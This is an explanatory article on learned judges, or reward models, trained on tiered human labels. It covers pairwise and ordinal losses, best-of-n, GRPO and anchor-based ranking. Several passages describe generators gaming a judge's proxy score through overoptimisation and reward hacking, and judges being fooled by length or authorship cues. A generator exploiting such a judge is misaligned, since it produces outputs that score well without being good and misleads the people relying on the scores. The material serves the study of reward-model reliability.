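# Learned judges trained on labelled examples: how they rank a generator's outputs, how they are gamed, and what helps

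## The generator, the judge and the labelled examples

A learned judge is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model, called the generator. It learns from outputs that people have sorted by quality, then predicts how people would sort new ones. Developers use the scores either to select the highest-scoring outputs or to train the generator to produce outputs that score higher. Both uses are common in building chat assistants, where the training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and the judge is usually called a reward model.

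Judges matter most where no program can check the answer. Developers can reward a model directly for getting a sum right or writing code that passes its tests, but no such test exists for a short story. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) calls tasks of this kind "fuzzy". In one of its two test cases, a generator receives a topic of one to five words and writes a story of about 1,000 words on it, which a strong language model then marks from 0 to 100. Suppose instead that human readers sort the stories into three tiers: poor, fair and good. A story labelled with its tier is an exemplar, and the exemplars are the judge's only evidence of what these readers want.

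### From labels to scores

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the sequence that became standard. Theirs is the paper behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They began by fine-tuning a language model on answers that people had written, which gave them a generator that could at least attempt the task. The generator then produced several answers to each prompt, labellers ranked the answers from best to worst, and the researchers fitted a judge to the rankings. Only then did they train the generator to raise the judge's scores. The generator as it stood before this last stage is the reference policy. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the outputs.)

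The judge is usually a language model too. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Ouyang and colleagues replaced that layer with one that outputs a single number. Fitting adjusts the model until its numbers agree with the labels, using a loss that either compares outputs in pairs or respects the order of the tiers. Some judges keep the ordinary final layer and write an assessment in prose that ends with a mark. Optimisation can use either kind of judge in the same way, because both take in a story and output a number.

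Readers don't do all the scoring themselves, mostly because there is too much of it. When every grade comes straight from the expert, Ye and Benton train on about 100,000 graded samples. At 250 words a minute, a person needs four minutes to read a 1,000-word story, so 100,000 stories would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time reading. A small team could read a few thousand stories in a few weeks.

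Grading also has to be fast. The generator writes each batch of stories only after finishing its previous training step, so they cannot be graded in advance, and the next step cannot start until they are graded. Ye and Benton's story generator writes 64 stories per step, so a single reader would delay each step by more than four hours.

The InstructGPT figures are less lopsided than this suggests. About 40 labellers took part, and the judge's training data held four to nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts, or at least 130,000 answers in total. One training run of the generator then needed 256,000 scores from the judge, less than twice as many. But the same judge scored answers from generators of three sizes, each with a run of that length, and no labeller had seen those answers.

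Training now raises the judge's score, called the proxy reward, instead of directly raising the quality that readers care about, called the gold reward. In experiments, a trusted measure often stands in for the gold reward, as the strong language model does for Ye and Benton. The two rewards agree fairly well on stories like the exemplars, but they may not after the generator has been trained to raise the proxy over thousands of stories. The general form of this risk is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Lambert gives the popular wording in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture from a course on RLHF: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

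Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, so a held-out test set reveals the problem. A generator that has been trained too far still earns high scores from the judge on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect quality. The gold reward can fall while the proxy reward is still rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

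### Three things called a critic

Some papers call the judge a critic, which causes trouble, because two other kinds of model carry the same name.

One kind of model writes criticisms of a draft in prose, such as a note that the ending contradicts the second paragraph, and a person or another model then acts on them. Ye and Benton cite a 2024 paper by McAleese and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, as an example. A judge may also write such notes before giving its score, but the optimiser uses only the score.

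The other comes from actor-critic reinforcement learning. There the actor is the generator, and the critic is a value estimator, a model that predicts partway through an output how much reward is still to come. Three hundred words into a story, for example, it predicts the score the judge will give the finished piece. If the actual score is higher than predicted, training makes the story's words more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts reward models that learn from fixed labels with value estimators, which learn from the generator's current outputs and have to keep changing as the generator changes.

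The judge and the value estimator are easy to confuse because they can start as the same network. Ouyang and colleagues initialised their value estimator from the judge, then kept training the estimator throughout the run while the judge stayed fixed. In the sense relevant to stories, a judge scores finished outputs and does not make forecasts.

### Choosing the best of n

The simplest way to use a judge, called best-of-n, involves no further training. The generator writes n stories on one topic, the judge scores them all, and the system returns the story with the highest score.

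Best-of-16 sampling changes the distribution of stories that reach a reader without changing the generator's weights. A single draw has a 10% chance of being a story that the judge would rank in the top tenth of the generator's work. With best-of-16, the chance rises to about 81%, because it fails only when all 16 draws miss.

KL divergence puts a number on such a shift. For an optimised policy π, a reference policy π_ref and a prompt x, it is

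D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the two policies give every output the same probability, the ratio is always 1 and the divergence is 0. If the optimised policy's outputs are typically e times (about 2.7 times) as probable as they were under the reference policy, the divergence is about 1 nat. The divergence measures how far the outputs have moved but does not measure whether they have improved.

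For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from ranks alone. Each possible story has a position u in the judge's ordering, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Stories from the reference policy are spread evenly over these positions, with density 1. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the log of the ratio of the two densities at position u is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u over the stories that best-of-n returns is −1/n, so the average log ratio is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835, or about 1.8 nats.

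The divergence grows slowly with n, reaching 3.2 nats at n = 64 and only 5.9 at n = 1,000. It also doesn't depend on the quality of the judge, so a judge that gave each possible story a fixed, arbitrary score would move the outputs by the same 1.8 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, not the exact equality that many papers had stated. Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Selection can at most return the better output every time, which is a shift of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

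For stories, by contrast, the formula is normally almost exact. Beirami and colleagues show that it overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no single output has a probability above δ. Any particular 1,000-word story is normally far less likely than one in a million, and with δ at one in a million and n = 16, the formula overshoots by less than 0.0005 nats.

Their analysis assumes that no two outputs tie, but a judge that returned only "poor", "fair" or "good" would produce ties constantly. If it called a third of the reference policy's stories good, and the system chose at random among the ties, the shift could never exceed log 3, about 1.1 nats, however large n was, so the extra draws would be wasted.

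### Training on the judge's scores

Best-of-n has to generate n stories each time somebody wants one, and it can pick only from what the reference policy produces. Reinforcement learning instead changes the generator itself.

In one training step of Ye and Benton's story setting, the generator writes eight stories on each of eight topics, and the judge scores all 64. The algorithm uses the scores to calculate each story's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than expected. It then adjusts the generator's weights to make the tokens of stories with a positive advantage more probable and those of stories with a negative advantage less probable. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the push. A clipping rule keeps the step small by giving a token no further push once its probability has moved about 20% in the intended direction from its value when the generator wrote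 the story. The next step uses new topics and the slightly changed generator. An InstructGPT run uses 256,000 answers in batches of 512, which makes 500 rounds of scoring and updating.

Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence. Unlike best-of-n, this kind of training has no simple formula for the divergence, so researchers estimate it by sampling outputs from the trained generator and averaging the log ratio of their probabilities under the trained and reference policies. They can then compare both methods on the same scale.

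Algorithms differ in what they count as "expected". PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Ouyang and colleagues used, relies on a value estimator. That is expensive: as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, this extra model is often as large as the generator. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one and compares each output with the others in its group, the outputs written for the same prompt. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the advantage of output i, with reward r_i in a group of G, as

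A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

Suppose the judge scores four stories about a lighthouse at 52, 58, 60 and 70. The mean is 60. The squared distances from the mean are 64, 4, 0 and 100, which average 42, so the standard deviation is about 6.48.

| Story | Judge's score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | −8 | −1.23 |
| B | 58 | −2 | −0.31 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 0 |
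| D | 70 | +10 | +1.54 |

Training makes story D more probable and A and B less probable, and C has no effect. The figures depend on a convention. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four raises the standard deviation to 7.48 and lowers D's advantage to 1.34. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, lists this choice, the group's size and the variety of its scores among the things that affect the estimate.

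Adding 20 to all four scores leaves the advantages unchanged, so a judge that is too generous across the board does no harm here. The judge has to get the order and spacing of stories on the same topic right. In their instructions for writing grading rubrics, Ye and Benton therefore ask for agreement with the expert on advantage, not on the absolute score.

Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to justify. Scores of 59.2, 59.8, 60 and 61 produce the same advantages as those in the table, so a lead of one point counts for as much as a lead of ten. When Ye and Benton's expert grader marked the same story repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. A one-point lead therefore means very little, but the algorithm still gives it full weight. Lambert discusses a variant that omits the division. The objection is that this also weakens the signal from hard prompts, where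 only one or two outputs out of many succeed and there may be the most to learn.

If all the scores in a group are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations prevent this by adding a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage in the group zero. Equal scores would be common if the judge returned only a tier, since eight stories on one topic by the same generator may well all be fair. Both ways of optimising therefore work better with a judge that learned from three tiers but scores on a continuous scale.

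## How a judge learns from examples sorted into tiers

Developers can get from three tiers to a continuous score by several methods, which differ in how much of the readers' grading they use.

### Turning tiers into pairs

The most common method uses only the order of the tiers. Developers pair examples from different tiers, such as a good story and a fair one, and train the judge to score the better one higher.

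The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by paired comparisons. If the judge gives stories A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the model puts the probability that a reader prefers A at

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. When readers have put A in the higher tier, the loss for the pair is

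−log σ(r_A − r_B).

The loss is 0.31 if A leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. The pairs that the judge gets most wrong therefore have the most influence on training.

Suppose readers grade eight stories about a lighthouse and call three poor, three fair and two good. Eight stories make 28 pairs, of which 21 contain stories from different tiers: nine fair with poor, six good with poor and six good with fair. The basic method drops the other seven, whose stories share a tier. Keeping each pair to a single topic stops the judge from learning which topics readers prefer.

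*LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for creative writing, includes a Bradley–Terry judge for stories, built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge agreed with human preferences 78% of the time on the benchmark. The researchers then had it rank new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and asked people to choose between high-ranked and low-ranked stories. People picked the high-ranked story 57% of the time and the low-ranked one 41%. The best untrained language-model judge did no better than chance on this second test, so the training had helped. The trained judge was still much less reliable on new machine-written stories than on the benchmark's own pairs.

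Training on pairs discards part of what the readers recorded. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change it, and training cannot fix an absolute level. If each pair contains two stories on the same topic, the level can also vary between topics, and a score of 4 may mean a good story about lighthouses but a poor one about tax offices. This doesn't harm best-of-n or GRPO, but the scores don't show whether the best of 16 stories is good.

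The loss also doesn't account for the distance between tiers. A good story's win over a poor one counts the same as its win over a fair one. The judge will usually score the poor story lower than the fair one, because poor stories also lose to fair ones, but the labels don't specify how much lower.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry judge also loses information about how readers disagree. If 60% of readers prefer story A to story B, the judge records only a small lead for A of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. The lead is the same whether all the readers find the stories close or two camps hold strong and opposite views.

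### Learning the cut-points

Ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, works on single stories and uses the tiers directly. The judge still gives each story one score, s. Training also learns cut-points on the same scale: θ₁ separates poor from fair, and θ₂ separates fair from good. Numbering the tiers 1 to 3, the model is

P(tier ≤ k) = σ(θ_k − s).

Suppose training sets θ₁ to −1 and θ₂ to 1.5, and the judge gives a story a score of 0.8. The probability that a reader calls it poor is σ(−1.8), or 0.14. The probability that a reader calls it poor or fair is σ(0.7), or 0.67. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.53 for fair, which leaves 0.33 for good. The loss is minus the log of the probability of the label the reader gave.

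| Reader's label | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.14 | 1.95 |
| Fair | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Good | 0.33 | 1.10 |

If a story is labelled good, training raises its score, lowers the upper cut-point θ₂, or both. The labels therefore determine the width of the fair tier, so nobody has to set it in advance. In this example the tier is 2.5 points wide, and θ₂ would have been higher if the readers had seldom called anything good.

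The cut-points also provide an absolute scale, which pairs don't. Any story that scores 1.5 has an even chance of being labelled good, whatever its topic, so a developer can reject all 16 candidates if none reaches 1.5.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues prove in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) that once every exemplar's score falls between the right cut-points, multiplying all the scores and cut-points by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. Training would therefore keep increasing both forever, so they add a penalty on large cut-points to stop this.

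Two cut-points can also separate quality from disagreement. Fang and colleagues' judge gives each output a mean and a standard deviation, as if readers' opinions of it followed a bell curve. Pairs alone cannot pin down both numbers, but the chances of clearing two fixed thresholds can. Put the thresholds at 0 and 1, and take a story that 10% of readers call poor, 80% fair and 10% good. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation 0.39. A story that splits readers 35%, 30% and 35% has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.30. (The paper calls the thresholds "anchors", though they are lines on a scale and not outputs to compare against.)

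On one of four datasets, the tier labels raised a small judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of judges, from 72% to between 78% and 82%. The gains held up fairly well when only half the tier labels were available. However, the labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek's language models, not from people, so part of the gain may come from those stronger judges' knowledge.

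### Grading the preference

Many annotators record which output they prefer and how much better it is, but developers have not always used the extra information. Llama 3's annotators chose among four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's developers merged the top two grades and discarded pairs given the lower two.

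Earlier attempts to keep the grades changed the Bradley–Terry loss. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three such changes, all of which use numbers that someone has to choose. Llama 2's developers tried requiring a lead of 3 points for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and none for the weakest grade. The developers of the HelpSteer2 dataset multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1 instead. Others treated the grade as a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest. The same changes would work with tiers if good against poor were treated as a stronger preference than good against fair.

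Liu and colleagues propose giving the numbers a meaning that annotators can follow: "slightly better" should mean that 75% of people would prefer this output. If z is that share and d is the difference in scores, the loss is

−z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d).

With z = 0.75, the loss is lowest when the better story scores log 3, or about 1.1 points, higher than the other. With z = 0.5, it is lowest when the scores are equal. The method can therefore treat pairs from the same tier as ties and train on them, including the seven lighthouse pairs that the basic method dropped.

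Researchers tested judges trained with two, three or five possible labels per pair. On RewardBench, a one-billion-parameter Llama judge reached 76.7% accuracy with two labels, 80.2% with a third label for ties and 81.0% with five, so most of the gain came from allowing ties. On pairs like those in the training data, the three versions were within half a point of each other. The researchers simulated the labels from a larger reward model's scores rather than collecting them from annotators and drew them so that they were right on average. The results therefore show how much finer labels can help when raters use them without bias.

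Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs fixed and made a quarter to three-quarters of them ties. Accuracy rose slightly on familiar data, but on RewardBench it rose in some cases and fell in others. A judge trained only on ties failed completely, because giving every output the same score satisfies all the labels.

Afsharrad and colleagues instead apply cut-points to the difference between two scores, and the model learns during training how large a lead "slightly better" implies. They compared this method with the three patches on two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks. Their main version came first in seven of the twelve comparisons and one of the patches came first in four, so the method helps, but not consistently.

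The size of the mistakes changed more than their number. On RewardBench, one of their judges made 282 errors, against 433 for a plain Bradley–Terry judge. When it ranked the worse output higher, the average gap was 0.5 points, against 3.8 for the Bradley–Terry judge. The penalty on large cut-points probably shrinks all the scores, which would explain some of that drop. Still, a generator has less to gain from a judge's error when the error is small.

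### A probability for each rating

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, which assigns a probability to each possible rating of an output. The method prompts a language model to rate the output from 1 to 9 and uses the probability the model assigns to each digit as the next token, which requires no new final layer. The judge's score is the average rating, weighted by these probabilities.

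Training still uses pairs. For outputs A and B, the probability that A gets the higher rating is

P(A beats B) = Σᵢ p_A(i) · Σ_{j<i} p_B(j).

For example, suppose A has probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for ratings 1, 2 and 3, and B has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A wins with a 2 if B gets a 1, which has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A wins with a 3 if B gets a 1 or a 2, which has probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A therefore wins with probability 0.63. The two tie with probability 0.05 + 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.26, and B wins with the remaining 0.11.

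If people preferred A, the loss is −log 0.63, or 0.46. Only outright wins for A reduce the loss, so training keeps pushing A's probability towards the top rating and B's towards the bottom. For example, moving 0.1 of A's probability from 2 to 3 raises its chance of winning from 0.63 to 0.66, because A now beats B in cases where both would have got a 2.

The ratings described so far have no absolute meaning. Chen and colleagues add tier labels by reserving ratings 1 to 3 for bad outputs, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 7 to 9 for good ones. In the simplest version, training on a pair labelled good and bad rewards only probability that falls in those two bands. It rewards every combination of ratings inside the bands equally, so moving the good output from 7 to 9 gains nothing, and training no longer widens the gap between the two outputs' ratings. Their fix, "region flooding", extends the rewarded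 area from the square where the two bands meet to a larger triangle, so that training again rewards higher ratings for the winner and lower ones for the loser. Training can mix pairs with and without tier labels.

Without tier labels, their best judge averaged 74.2 over four benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o, the best earlier result in their comparison. To isolate the effect of the method, they also trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same data with the Bradley–Terry loss. That version scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower on each benchmark.

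The tier labels added nothing on average.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Without tier labels | With tier labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 70.4 | 70.3 | −0.1 |
| 14 billion | 72.6 | 72.3 | −0.3 |
| 32 billion | 74.2 | 73.9 | −0.3 |
| 72 billion | 73.1 | 73.8 | +0.7 |

Chen and colleagues exclude RewardBench from a second average because some models may have seen its questions in training. The labels raise that average by 0.3 to 1.0 points at every size. The researchers suspect the labels themselves were the problem. GPT-4o assigned the tiers, and people corrected them only where an answer could be checked, as in mathematics.

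A second experiment supports this, using role-playing dialogues, which are much closer to stories than mathematics is. Six experts graded the dialogues, and a label counted only if at least two of them agreed. Tier labels raised the overall score from 64.3 to 65.4, and from 68.1 to 70.2 when the researchers mixed in general data without tiers. A plain Bradley–Terry judge scored 63.5 without the general data and 66.3 with it.

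Tiers improved the absolute scores more. With them, the 32-billion-parameter judge mostly scored a set of excellent answers 7 to 9 and a set of bad ones 1 to 3. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

Chen and colleagues also tried treating the tiers as three unrelated classes. A judge that returned only the most likely tier averaged 54.3, since it could not rank two outputs it had placed in the same tier. Averaging over the three tiers' probabilities raised that to 70.6, and the full method reached 73.9 with the same labels. Most of the improvement came from using all the probabilities instead of only the largest.

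### A judge trained on experts' ratings

Benchmarks like these include mathematics and code, where an answer is either right or wrong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, describes a judge of philosophical arguments, which is more like a story judge because only careful readers can say what is good.

The judge's exemplars come from a set of 951 critiques of positions in fields such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 overall and on qualities such as clarity and correctness. The group, from Redwood Research and Anthropic, wants to measure reasoning on questions where practical feedback is lacking (*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026).

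The judge is Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight language model, which rates a critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. As in Chen and colleagues' method, the score is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Unlike in their method, the training target is a bell curve over the digits, centred on the expert's rating. For a rating of 7 and a standard deviation of one digit, the target probabilities are about 40% for 7, 24% each for 6 and 8, and 5% each for 5 and 9. If the judge were trained on the average alone, it could split its probability evenly between 5 and 9 and still be marked correct. The bell curve prevents this and allows for the expert being slightly off.

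The developers divided the critiques into training and test sets in five ways. They measured how often the judge put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, weighting each mistake by the difference between the expert's ratings. Fine-tuning reduced the error in all five splits and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that reasoned at length before rating. One split had only 343 training critiques.

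Most of the gain came from scoring bad critiques more accurately, especially those written by language models. On one test set, the untrained judge gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or less, and to 10% of the human-written critiques rated that low. After training, both figures were zero.

Training could have produced this result by teaching the judge to mark down prose that sounds like a language model. The dataset may also have exaggerated the problem, because its creators deliberately included some model-written critiques that other judges had overrated. To test for reliance on style, the developers had the critiques reworded and translated into Mandarin. The trained judge kept its advantage on the rewordings, but it did worse than the untrained judge on the translations in two of the five splits.

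Too little training may explain part of that. In a follow-up on one split, the developers trained for twelve passes through the data instead of three, and the results improved in both languages.

| Ranking error on one split | Untrained | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

These tests make it unlikely that the judge merely memorised particular wordings. They are weaker evidence that it doesn't rely on cues that survive rewording, such as length or the number of points a critique makes. No one had yet trained a generator against this judge, and its developers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge when someone does.

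### How labels mislead

The raters who produced these labels were specialists with a detailed rubric, but they still disagreed at first. Four to six of them independently rated the same 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. Many of these arose because raters had read a critique or a position differently. Discussion settled all but three of the large disagreements. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes results on this dataset, reports an estimated ceiling of about 0.85 for a judge's correlation with the ratings. Once a judge is near that level, the labels cannot be used to tell whether it has improved.

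Cooper and colleagues found the middle of the scale hardest to rate. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, two raters could differ by almost 0.3 on a critique's strength without being able to say why. Near the ends, much smaller differences usually had a clear cause. Graders of stories will probably have the same trouble with the fair tier, where many stories near either boundary could have been given the adjacent tier's label instead.

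A judge can tolerate many labelling errors. Afsharrad and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels on graded pairs and found that shifting some or even all of them by one grade barely changed the judge's accuracy, because the cut-points moved to compensate. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random made no noticeable difference either, and the judge still learned something useful with half of them replaced. Random errors largely cancel out over many examples, but errors that follow some feature of the text do not, because the judge can learn that feature.

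A shortage of examples at the extremes is harder to fix. The average critique in Cooper and colleagues' dataset scored only a little over 0.3, and many positions had a single critique or only bad ones, which leaves a ranking loss with little to compare. A set of graded stories could easily have too few good ones. Suppose readers grade ten stories on each of 100 topics and call 5% of them good. If those 50 good stories are spread at random, about 60 topics will have none. The judge will then be least reliable on the top tier, which is where optimisation will push the generator.

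The most serious problem arises when a surface trait correlates with the tiers. In Cooper and colleagues' dataset, critiques by language models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. The researchers warn that a judge could do well by using these differences instead of assessing the arguments. Hiding the source from the raters did not fully help, because the raters could often recognise a language model's writing. A story collection would have the same flaw if its good tier came from published authors and its poor tier from an old language model. The judge might learn to detect who wrote a story, and a test set drawn from the same collection would not reveal the problem.

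Judges without this kind of training tend to make the opposite error, favouring text that reads like a model's. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that language-model judges score predictable text higher than people do, and Tutone and colleagues, who found that a judge favoured typical AI style over human-written stories. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), language models and human experts wrote the same missing sections of academic papers, and judges chose the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge.

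The researchers reversed that result by optimising the judge's grading rubrics on sections written by human experts, and the new rubrics also ranked the human versions higher on held-out papers. But if every comparison pairs a good human text with a weaker model text, a rubric that rewards signs of human authorship would pass the same test. Including weak human sections and strong model sections would show whether a rubric rewards quality or authorship.

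*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses two easy checks. It measures how many words the better and worse answers share, then paraphrases the answers and tests whether judges still prefer the same ones. For stories, the first thing to measure is how well length alone predicts the tier. If the longer story is the better one in 80% of pairs, a judge with 80% accuracy may have learned only to prefer longer stories. Paraphrasing would not reveal this, because a paraphrase is usually about as long as the original. The collection needs enough long poor stories and short good ones that length no longer helps predict the tier.

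## How a candidate is ranked against the exemplars

A trained judge can score a new story, called a candidate, without reading any exemplars, because training has adjusted its weights to fit them. Developers can also give the judge exemplars along with the candidate. The judge then either compares the candidate with one exemplar at a time or reads several graded exemplars before scoring the candidate.

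| Design | What the judge reads | What it returns | Calls for eight candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring alone | Topic and candidate | A score | 8 |
| Comparing with anchors | Topic, candidate and one anchor | The better of the two | 8 per anchor |
| Exemplars in the prompt | Topic, candidate and graded exemplars or a reference answer | A mark | 8, with longer prompts |

An anchor is a fixed output that the judge compares with every candidate on the same topic.

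### Scoring the candidate alone

Scoring each candidate on its own takes the least computation, and it suits judges whose final layer outputs a number. Judges that write an assessment first tend to give coarser scores. In *RRC* (Ranking-Based Reward Construction), Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained such a judge to label single answers and used the probability of the positive label as the score. About 42% of the scores fell below 0.1 and 46% above 0.9. The judge had usually reached a verdict in its written reasoning before it gave the label. Two good stories would both score close to 1, even if one were clearly better.

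Learned judges are better at comparing answers than at scoring them individually. Researchers trained one judge to score answers and another to compare them, using the same preference data, and the comparison judge was clearly better at picking the preferred answer. It lost most of that advantage when they used its probabilities as rewards. In a solution published in August 2026, they counted its verdicts instead.

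### Counting the anchors beaten

The judge compares each candidate with each of n anchors. The reward for candidate oᵢ on prompt x is

r(x, oᵢ) = α · Σₖ 1[oᵢ beats aₖ],

where aₖ is the k-th anchor and the bracket is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The reward is therefore proportional to the number of anchors beaten. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.1, though the exact value matters little because GRPO rescales the rewards.

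Anchors can help only if the judge reads the candidate and the anchor together. If it scores each text separately, the candidate's score minus the anchor's is the log-odds that the candidate wins under the Bradley–Terry model, as Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative Reward Models*. Subtracting the same anchor's score from every candidate leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

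Suppose the anchors for the lighthouse topic are four exemplars that readers have graded: one poor, two fair and one good. The generator writes four candidates, and the judge compares each one with all four anchors, making 16 comparisons.

| Candidate | Poor | Fair 1 | Fair 2 | Good | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Win | Loss | Loss | Loss | 0.1 | −1.41 |
| B | Win | Win | Loss | Loss | 0.2 | 0 |
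| C | Win | Win | Loss | Loss | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | Win | Win | Win | Loss | 0.3 | +1.41 |

Candidate D beats both fair stories and loses to the good one, which places it near the boundary between those tiers. If the judge wrongly prefers the second fair story to D, three candidates have two wins each. Their advantages are all 0.58, while A's falls to −1.73. This one error removes D's lead, so training favours two middling stories as strongly as the best one.

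The tiers can reveal some errors that a count of wins would miss. If a candidate beats the good anchor but loses to a fair one, either the judge has made a mistake or its preferences are inconsistent, and a developer can repeat the comparison.

Repeating every comparison and taking a majority vote also helps. If the judge is right 80% of the time, it gets all four of a candidate's comparisons right only 41% of the time. With three votes per comparison, that rises to 64%, provided the errors are independent. Voting doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as always picking the longer story, because the judge repeats the same mistake in every vote.

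The order of the two texts matters too, because language-model judges are often biased towards the first text or the second. If the candidate always came first and the judge favoured that position, every candidate would gain extra wins. The candidates might stay in the same order, but more of them would tie at the top. Wang and colleagues assign the two positions at random, which turns a consistent bias into noise that voting can reduce. A stricter method is to compare each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdict changes, but this doubles the number of comparisons.

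### Anchors or rival candidates

With m candidates and n anchors, the judge makes m × n comparisons. Wang and colleagues also tested a version without anchors, in which the judge compares every candidate with every other and counts the wins, making m(m − 1)/2 comparisons. Using anchors takes fewer comparisons only if there are fewer than half as many anchors as candidates, though Wang and colleagues present it as the more efficient option. Their main experiments used eight of each, so the version with anchors needed 64 comparisons per prompt, while the version without them needed only 28. With 16 candidates and four anchors, the figures would be 64 and 120.

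*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a method that reduces the number of comparisons by splitting the group into random pairs, so eight candidates need only four. The method discards ties, so a prompt on which every pair ties provides no training signal.

Comparing rival candidates with each other also hides how much they differ. If the judge ranks eight stories consistently, their win counts are always 0 to 7 and the top story's advantage is always 1.53, whether the stories are almost identical or very different. Against anchors, eight nearly identical stories would win about the same number of comparisons and receive about the same reward, so the rewards preserve some information about the size of the differences.

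In RRC, the anchors come from the reference policy and have no human labels, so they are quick to produce. Generating eight anchors for each of the 7,500 training prompts, or 60,000 outputs in total, took about an hour on 16 GPUs.

The stated reason for taking the anchors from a fixed reference policy is to keep the reward for a given story constant during training. If the anchors came from the current generator, they would improve with each update, and the same story would receive a lower reward later in training.

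The experiments used GRPO, which weakens that argument because an equal fall in reward across the whole group cancels out. The results are also inconclusive on this point. This table shows the main results for a generator based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with judges of the same size.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | – |
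| Scores from a scoring judge | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 8.2 |
| Probabilities from a comparing judge | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 10.5 |
| Wins over rival candidates | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 13.2 |
| Wins over anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 10.6 |
| Wins over anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 11.8 |

The three benchmarks test open-ended chat, and language models grade the answers. Counting wins was clearly better than using probabilities. The extra computation doesn't explain the gain. With a smaller judge and equal numbers of judge calls, using anchors scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval2, while using probabilities scored at most 32.8. But comparing against rival candidates scored 36.4 there, so anchors were not consistently better than a group of rivals that changes with the generator.

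Adding anchors helped at first, and 8 or 16 gave most of the gain. At 256, performance levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because many anchors were too similar to add information.

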